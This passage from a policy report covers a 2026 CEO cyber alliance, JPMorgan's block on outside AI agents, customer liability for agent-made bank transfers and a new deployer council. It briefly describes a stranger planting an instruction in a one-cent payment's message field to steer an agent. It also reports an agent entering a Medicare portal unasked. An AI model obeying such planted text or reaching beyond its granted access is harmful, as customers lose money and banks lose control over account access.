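
The alliance's growth from nine companies to fifty has not removed the problems that Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC and Brian Harrell, formerly of CISA, pointed out in May. A larger alliance has more opportunities to duplicate the ISACs' warnings, and adding members does not give it any more right to secret intelligence.

The concerns about conflicts of interest are inferences from the membership and the plan, and nobody has shown that a member has misused its position.

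Sellers of AI have a stake in how the ACI defines secure adoption, because a strict definition would slow their sales. A loose one could leave buyers with the losses. Buyers greatly outnumber sellers in the alliance, which limits this danger, but sellers know far more about the products. The ACI could have buyers write the safeguards and ask sellers to comment on drafts.

JPMorgan's position is more complicated because of its Security and Resiliency Initiative, which it has since extended across Europe. Michael Dell, whose company is an ACI member, is one of the initiative's advisers, as Paoli reported. If a utility told an ACI working group that its control systems were dangerously old and would cost $200 million to replace, JPMorgan's lenders would like to know that before setting the interest rate on the utility's next loan, and the bank's investment bankers might see a deal. Banks already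 have rules that stop some departments from passing secrets to others. The ACI needs similar rules for all its members, or companies will keep their worst problems to themselves.

Lobbying is a concern because the ACI combines technical work with political influence. An official who depends on the members for information about attacks will find it harder to ignore them when they oppose a rule. Members on both sides of the AI market may also agree most easily on policies that burden neither side, such as light regulation for everyone. But the government needs to hear from companies that run the grid and the payment system, and a rule written without their input could slow patching. If the alliance published its policy proposals, outsiders could judge which ones serve the public.

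In response to worries about small operators, the ACI promises that its work will benefit "the broader critical infrastructure community – not only its members" and says it will share best practices and practical insights with operators of all sizes. The promise is believable because such advice is easy to share. But a water utility with two technicians and twenty-year-old software mainly needs time, money and equipment rather than advice, which it can already get free from CISA.

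The promise also doesn't clearly cover warnings. If members learn that attackers are using a flaw in a common pump controller, a best-practice paper three months later won't help a utility outside the alliance. Large companies have a selfish reason to pass such warnings on quickly, because an attack on a small utility could cut off water to their own offices and data centers. Members could also give small operators patches they have already tested, which would be more useful than most written advice.

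### October to December

On 24 November the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI) announced that chief executives from six more sectors had joined: chemicals, commercial facilities, critical manufacturing, defense, food and agriculture, and healthcare. The alliance now covers 12 of the 16 sectors that the government considers critical (ACI, 2026). The other four are dams, emergency services, government facilities and nuclear power, though several of the alliance's energy members already run nuclear plants. The alliance said it expected to add companies "small and large".

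The ACI also described a "two-way channel" with ISACs, trade associations and sector councils. This partly answers Weiss, whose own sector had just joined. The ACI did not explain whether it would send its warnings through the ISACs or separately. Using the ISACs would give a hospital one set of instructions and also reach small operators, while separate warnings would leave the hospital with the problem Weiss described.

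The same day, the ACI published *The Warning Before the Wave*, a guide for chief executives and senior technical staff on preparing for AI-driven cyberattacks. It tells chief executives to decide which assets matter most and to test how they would respond and recover (Geller, 2026). The ACI put the guide on LinkedIn, where companies outside the alliance can read it, and this is the clearest sign so far that it means to share its work.

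For a water company, deciding what matters most means restoring the pumps and chlorine controls before the billing system. Testing recovery means rebuilding those controls from backups and timing it, because an untested backup may not work. This advice is sound but largely familiar. CISA had already told chief executives in its *Shields Up* guidance to take part in tests of their response plans and to report suspicious activity sooner. The ACI's version may have more effect because it comes from other chief executives, some of whose companies buy from or lend to the companies being advised.

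The ACI's announcement was unusually frank about outages. It said that recent disruptions had left people wondering how reliable the systems they depend on are, and that a change meant to improve a system can interrupt it. It attributed the disruptions to the unprecedented pace at which companies were replacing and repairing systems, which created more chances for something to go wrong, rather than to AI or attackers. Members have an interest in that explanation, since customers may forgive an outage more readily if they think it came from safety work. But in July the European Systemic Risk Board had given the same warning about hurried patching.

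The ACI recommended careful testing and staged rollouts. For example, a company with 20,000 machines might update 200 of them and wait two days before updating the rest. A faulty update would then take out 200 machines instead of 20,000, but if the update is sound, the delay leaves the other 19,800 open to attack for two extra days. How long to wait depends on how quickly attackers can use the flaw that the update fixes. Members could help one another by reporting when they first see an attack and when an update first fails.

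A week earlier, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* had made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It recommended making it a central aim of AI security policy to keep physical services running. The ACI's guide was for company executives, who can order a recovery test without waiting for Congress, though small utilities may need the government's help to pay for one.

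## September to December 2026: regulation, customers' AI agents and a second coalition

On 16 September 2026, two weeks before the ACI announced its enlarged membership, Dimon said he wanted "light-touch" federal rules for AI instead of a different law in each state. In October he told investors that JPMorgan would not let outside AI agents into its systems, and in November the bank helped found a second coalition, America's AI Deployer Council, to represent companies that use AI. These steps went beyond the ACI's work on cyberattacks because they concerned who makes the rules for AI and who pays when it goes wrong.

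### One federal rule or many state laws

Dimon has seldom asked for more regulation. According to Eastmoney's *摩根大通CEO戴蒙：建议对AI实施“轻度”的联邦级监管* (2026), which gives his remarks in Chinese translation, he said that AI could not be left entirely unregulated but that any rules should come from the federal government. He thought companies could hardly do business if the law differed from state to state.

Dimon's earlier remarks don't make clear what a light touch would include. In May he called for thoughtful regulation and suggested that banks and the government work together on a "mini Manhattan project", according to Fox Business' *Jamie Dimon on AI* (2026). In July he wanted the government to control access to models like Mythos. Such controls can be a heavy burden for a developer, as Anthropic found in June, but they require little from a bank. Dimon may want strict limits on a few dangerous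 models and few rules for everyone else. That position would be coherent, and it would suit a company that mostly uses AI.

Months earlier, Dimon had said that local negotiations between governments and employers over AI layoffs would work better than sweeping federal mandates, Fortune reported. That is compatible with his September remarks, because towns that lose different kinds of jobs need different plans, while an AI model works the same way in every state.

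#### The case for one rule

Suppose a bank uses the same AI agent to prepare loan decisions in all 50 states. One state requires an outside audit every year, another requires the reasons for each refusal in a set format, and a third bans some of the data the agent uses. The bank can maintain several versions of the agent and test each one separately, or it can meet all three states' requirements everywhere. Legislators in those three states would then in effect set the rules for borrowers in the other 47.

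Large companies were already making this argument in 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, a lobby of chief executives that Dimon once chaired, supported federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones. They warned that fragmented rules could weaken America's lead in AI, Just Security reported. JPMorgan also sent comments. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* found that calls for consistent state rules recurred across the submissions.

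A single rule would probably help smaller companies more than it would help JPMorgan. Unlike the bank, a regional lender or a young software company often can't afford lawyers to follow 50 state legislatures.

#### The case for state laws

Supporters of state laws can point out that there was little federal law to replace them. In September, President Trump dismissed calls for AI guardrails and said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", as CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported. A month later, AI founders gathering in San Francisco were cheering the White House's position, and Jamaica Gleaner's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) described the country as further from governing AI than a few years earlier. Overriding state laws then would leave many uses of AI with no specific rules.

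State officials have also noticed that the federal guidance on model risk leaves out AI agents. In September, a group of state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system and wanted Congress to take the opposite approach from the regulators, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

Banking offers a cautionary example. In the early 2000s several states passed laws against predatory mortgages, and in 2004 the OCC exempted national banks from much of this legislation, citing the need for uniform rules. Many critics later blamed that decision for letting bad lending continue until the financial crisis, and in 2010 Congress made it harder for the OCC to override state consumer laws. States can also correct their own mistakes. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending,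 then postponed its effective date.

Congress has been reluctant to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but he can't repeal them himself.

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. The federal financial privacy law of 1999 sets a floor. Dimon's complaint is about differences between states, and only a ceiling would remove those. A ceiling makes most sense for technical matters, such as how an agent identifies itself to a bank or what a developer must report after an incident, where having 50 different formats has no benefit. The argument for a ceiling is much weaker if the federal rule is so lenient that it mainly cancels stricter state rules. Companies will also have less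 reason to support a federal rule if Congress overrides state laws before writing it.

### The block on outside agents

Dimon said on JPMorgan's earnings call on 13 October that the bank was "not going to allow just any outside agent to come in" because it was too risky for clients and for the bank. Hong (2026), in *'You don't want rogue agents'*, also quotes a JPMorgan spokesperson, who said that the bank stops outside agents when it detects them trying to get into accounts with customers' usernames and passwords. The bank still supports data sharing that customers authorize through open banking providers, which connect apps to bank accounts.

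News coverage treated Meta's Muse as the obvious target. Meta launched Muse in September as a personal agent that sends emails, books travel and keeps a calendar. It also gives financial advice based on the balances, transactions and investments that customers share through Plaid, one of the largest open banking providers. Muse doesn't need the customer's password for this, so JPMorgan's statement doesn't seem to rule it out. The block would apply if a customer gave Muse a Chase password and asked it to pay a bill.

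On 22 October Axios reported that major US banks had found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts, and that some agents had contacted call centers. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that the Axios report relied on unnamed people and that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Axios named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo as responding to the problem but did not say that each had confirmed an incident. Morgan Stanley had begun restricting agents but said it had not seen any rogue ones on its platforms. The reports are better evidence that banks are worried than that customers have lost money.

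#### When an agent has the password

An agent that logs in as the customer typically goes through these steps:

1. The customer gives the username and password to the agent or to the company that runs it, which may store them for next time.
2. The agent opens the bank's website and types them in. If the bank texts a one-time code to the customer's phone, the customer passes it on, or the agent reads it from messages it can already see.
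3. The bank's computers check the password and the code, and both are correct. They may also look at the device, the location and the speed of typing, but an agent working in the customer's own browser can look very much like the customer.
4. The agent can now do nearly everything the customer can, which may include reading years of statements, adding a new payee and emptying the savings account.
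5. It reads each page, decides what to click and carries on until it considers the task finished.

A customer might ask an AI agent to pay a $200 electricity bill, and the agent might misread the page and send $2,000. The bank's records would show a normal login and a payment from the right account, but not the amount the customer requested. A stranger can also manipulate the agent by putting an instruction in the message field of a one-cent payment, which the agent will read when it checks recent transactions.

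A ban on such agents is hard to enforce. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks are struggling to tell an agent from the account's owner and are changing their terms of service to deal with the technology. Filters strict enough to catch agents may also lock out people whose own habits look automatic, such as a blind customer who uses software to fill in forms.

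#### When the bank hands out limited access

With a data interface, the customer picks a bank in the app, and the app sends them to the bank's own login page. The customer enters their password there, so the app never sees it, and chooses which accounts to share and for what purpose. The bank then gives the open banking provider a token, a long code that works only for the access the customer approved. When the agent asks the provider for the balance, the provider uses the token to get it.

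| | Login with the customer's password | Limited access through a data interface |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Nearly anything the customer can | Only what the customer and the bank allowed |
| What the bank can see | A login that looks like the customer's | Which company is asking, and for what |
| How the customer ends it | Changes the password | Cancels the permission |
| Damage if the agent misreads a page | Can include a wrong payment | Bad advice, if access is view-only |

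View-only access is still somewhat risky, because a list of someone's payments can reveal an illness or an affair, and the app may keep a copy after the customer cancels. It is also much less useful, because the agent can look at an electricity bill but the customer still has to pay it.

A bank can also let agents do more than view accounts without letting them make payments. In August the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The assistants could set up savings plans and, with the customer's approval, place trades, but they could not make payments or withdraw money. JPMorgan says it is working on a safer way for agents to connect. It could use a similar approval step, letting an agent prepare the $2,000 payment and asking the customer to confirm the amount in the bank's own app.

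### Who bears the loss

JPMorgan's executives said on the October call that customers could be liable if an AI agent using their credentials did something they didn't want. The executives are probably right under current US rules, at least when the agent simply makes a mistake.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, limit how much consumers can lose to unauthorized transfers and make the bank cover the rest. A customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50, and one who takes longer usually loses at most $500. The customer can lose more if an unauthorized transfer appears on a statement and goes unreported for over 60 days.

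However, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person could no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary on the regulation, a customer who lends a card to a relative or colleague is fully liable if that person takes out more than they agreed. If an AI company's agent is treated like that colleague, the customer who wanted to pay $200 loses the other $1,800 unless the electricity company returns it.

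The regulation doesn't fit AI agents perfectly, because it defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and an agent is neither. If a company runs the agent on its own servers, the customer has arguably given the password to that company. If the agent runs on the customer's laptop, a bank could argue that the customer made the transfer personally, using a faulty tool. The customer has a weak claim against the bank in both cases.

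The result changes when a criminal is involved:

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands an instruction and pays too much | The customer |
| The agent pays again after the customer has told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | Mostly the bank |
| A thief steals the password from the agent's company and sends money abroad | Mostly the bank |
| A criminal's fake agent tricks the customer into handing over the password | Mostly the bank |
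| A view-only agent gives bad advice and the customer pays the wrong person | The customer |

The regulation treats access obtained by fraud or robbery as unauthorized, and a customer's carelessness, even writing the PIN on the card, doesn't raise the liability caps. A bank can't use its contract to impose more liability than the law allows. New terms of service may give banks a reason to close an account or block an agent, but they won't shift the cost of a theft onto the customer.

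If a million customers gave their passwords to one young company and thieves broke into it, banks would have to refund most of the stolen money and then try to recover it from that company, which might be bankrupt. JPMorgan therefore has a financial reason for its policy that has little to do with a misread bill.

A customer can try to recover a loss from the agent's developer, but success depends on the contract and on ordinary law about faulty products and services. A clear federal rule would help. It could make a company that sells a payment agent responsible when the agent exceeds its instructions, since the company, unlike the customer, can improve the agent. Someone would still have to prove what the instructions were, so the agent would need to keep a record that the customer, the bank and the developer could all check.

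### Security or self-protection

Meta declined to tell Fortune whether Muse could still help with money if more banks shut agents out. It pointed instead to Poppy, a standard it is developing with the AI customer service company Sierra. Under Poppy, a personal agent would identify itself to a company and show that it had the customer's permission. Banks would then know who was using an account, but only for agents whose makers adopt the standard. Poppy would not prevent a properly identified agent from paying the wrong amount by mistake, or settle who refunds the customer.

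Companies whose agents need a password to move money lose far more from JPMorgan's policy than Plaid does. The policy steers people away from sharing passwords and toward providers like Plaid, which presents its link with Muse as a way to make managing money feel like a conversation.

Financial technology companies had accused JPMorgan of protecting its own business in an earlier dispute. In July 2025 the bank told providers such as Plaid that it would charge them for customers' data, and fintech trade groups said big banks were using fees to suppress competition. Plaid and JPMorgan reached an agreement that September that included a price. The block raises the same suspicion, although the earlier dispute was about money rather than rogue agents.

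Agents could hurt banks by making customers less passive. A customer with $20,000 in an account that pays 0.1% earns $20 a year. An agent that moved the money to an account paying 4% would earn the customer $800 a year, and the old bank would lose a cheap source of funds. If millions of people had such agents, banks would have to pay competitive rates to nearly everyone. A bank that lets agents view accounts but not move money still benefits from some customer inertia, because customers have to act on the advice themselves.

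Consumers want protection from bad transfers, but they also want to use their own information as they please. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires banks to give customers their financial data on request. It defines a consumer to include an agent or representative acting for a person, though Congress was thinking of human agents. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to implement this right. The advocacy group Consumer Reports welcomed the rule, but the bureau began rewriting it in 2025. The Act concerns information, so even a broad reading would not require a bank to let an AI agent make payments.

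The security argument has evidence behind it. Hong cites a September note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, about a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organizations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. But criminals ran those agents, and a ban on customers' agents would not have stopped them. OpenAI's agent that got into an Australian Medicare data portal is a closer comparison, because nobody had told it to break in.

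Security alone justifies JPMorgan's block on shared passwords, whether or not agents threaten its deposits. The charge of self-protection will be easier to judge once the bank's safer route exists. The charge will look weak if outside agents can use that route to move savings to another bank at a reasonable price and as easily as JPMorgan's own tools move money within the bank, but much stronger if they can only view accounts while JPMorgan offers customers its own agent that can make payments and transfers.

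### America's AI Deployer Council

Besides keeping out Muse, another company's AI, JPMorgan complained in November about its position as a customer of AI companies. America's AI Deployer Council launched on 19 November with seven members: FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy* (Mills, 2026) quotes the open letter setting out the council's agenda, in which the companies complain that policymakers have mostly ignored businesses like theirs when discussing AI. The letter says that deploying AI in people's everyday lives is different from building it.

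John Bailey, an adviser to the council, gave two practical examples in the same article.

#### Incident reports that stop at the regulator

AI developers have to report certain incidents to regulators, Bailey said, but they don't have to tell the businesses that use the models, which "are still mitigating the risk on the other side". California's 2025 law on frontier models, for example, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, which has to publish only an annual summary without names. If in March a model began ignoring limits on its access, a manufacturer using it to order parts might not learn about it until the next year's summary, and might not recognize that the incident involved its own AI supplier.

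Banks are better placed than most companies that deploy AI to learn of a supplier's problems. A rule that federal bank regulators adopted in 2021 requires certain service providers to warn their bank customers as soon as possible about a computer incident likely to disrupt services for four hours or more. The rule would apply to an AI company only if it provided a covered service, and a model that gave bad answers while running smoothly might not cause a disruption. Still, the rule shows that a duty to tell customers as well as officials can work.

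Large companies can also write such a duty into their contracts. In a February letter, *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws* (2026), JPMorgan Chase told its AI suppliers that their systems must meet the requirements of AI laws in several markets, because the bank relies on them to fulfill its own duties. A supplier that wants JPMorgan's business will take such a letter seriously. A rural hospital has no such influence, so a general rule would help it more than it would help the council's members.

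Developers can fairly object that telling thousands of customers the details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. The first notice could be short and confidential, covering which model has the problem, what kinds of task it affects and what to switch off until a fix arrives.

#### The danger of an abrupt shutdown

Bailey's other concern was a "kill switch". If officials or a developer suddenly withdrew a model for safety reasons, companies that had built it into critical systems could face new risks. Anthropic's customers briefly experienced this in June. The damage would be much greater if, for instance, an airline lost the model that rebooks passengers and crews during a winter storm.

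Whether customers should get notice before a shutdown depends on how much damage the model could do in the meantime and how much the notice would save them. If a flaw gives criminals a 1% chance each day of using a model to cause $1 billion of damage, leaving it on for one more day costs $10 million on average. Officials should then give a day's notice if it saves the companies using the model $30 million, but order an immediate shutdown if it saves them only $4 million. The companies that want to keep the model running know best how much notice would save them, but they have a reason to exaggerate it.

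Officials have options between full access and none. They could close a model to new users first, disable only the dangerous function, or let vetted operators continue for a few days, as the government did when it let selected American organizations return to Mythos 5 before everyone else. Deployers also have a responsibility to keep a tested backup, because a warning may be impossible when the model is already doing harm. A company that expects a guaranteed warning has less reason to pay for that backup.

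#### A different purpose from the ACI's

JPMorgan and FedEx belong to both groups. The council exists mainly to influence policy, which is only one part of the ACI's work on attacks and recovery. Several ACI members sell AI, so it would be awkward for the alliance to demand that AI suppliers report their failures to customers. None of the council's seven members sells AI models as its main business.

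The council therefore addresses dependence on a few AI suppliers, a danger that the ACI's September plan hardly mentioned. But it does so as a dissatisfied customer, and its two proposals would mostly place duties on developers and governments. Bailey offered no matching commitment from the seven companies, such as telling customers when an AI system has made a decision about them or reporting their own agents' failures.

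The council also wants to improve AI's reputation with a skeptical public. Bailey said deployers and developers had to do better at "surfacing the real benefits" of the technology. That effort could conflict with the demand for fuller incident reports, since a company that has just advertised its AI's benefits will be less eager to publicize a failure.

Axios's exclusive report on the launch quoted only the council's side, so it doesn't show how developers or regulators would respond. Developers might accept a duty to notify customers more readily than a limit on emergency shutdowns, because many already send customers security notices. A promise to keep a faulty model running could make them liable for the harm it causes.
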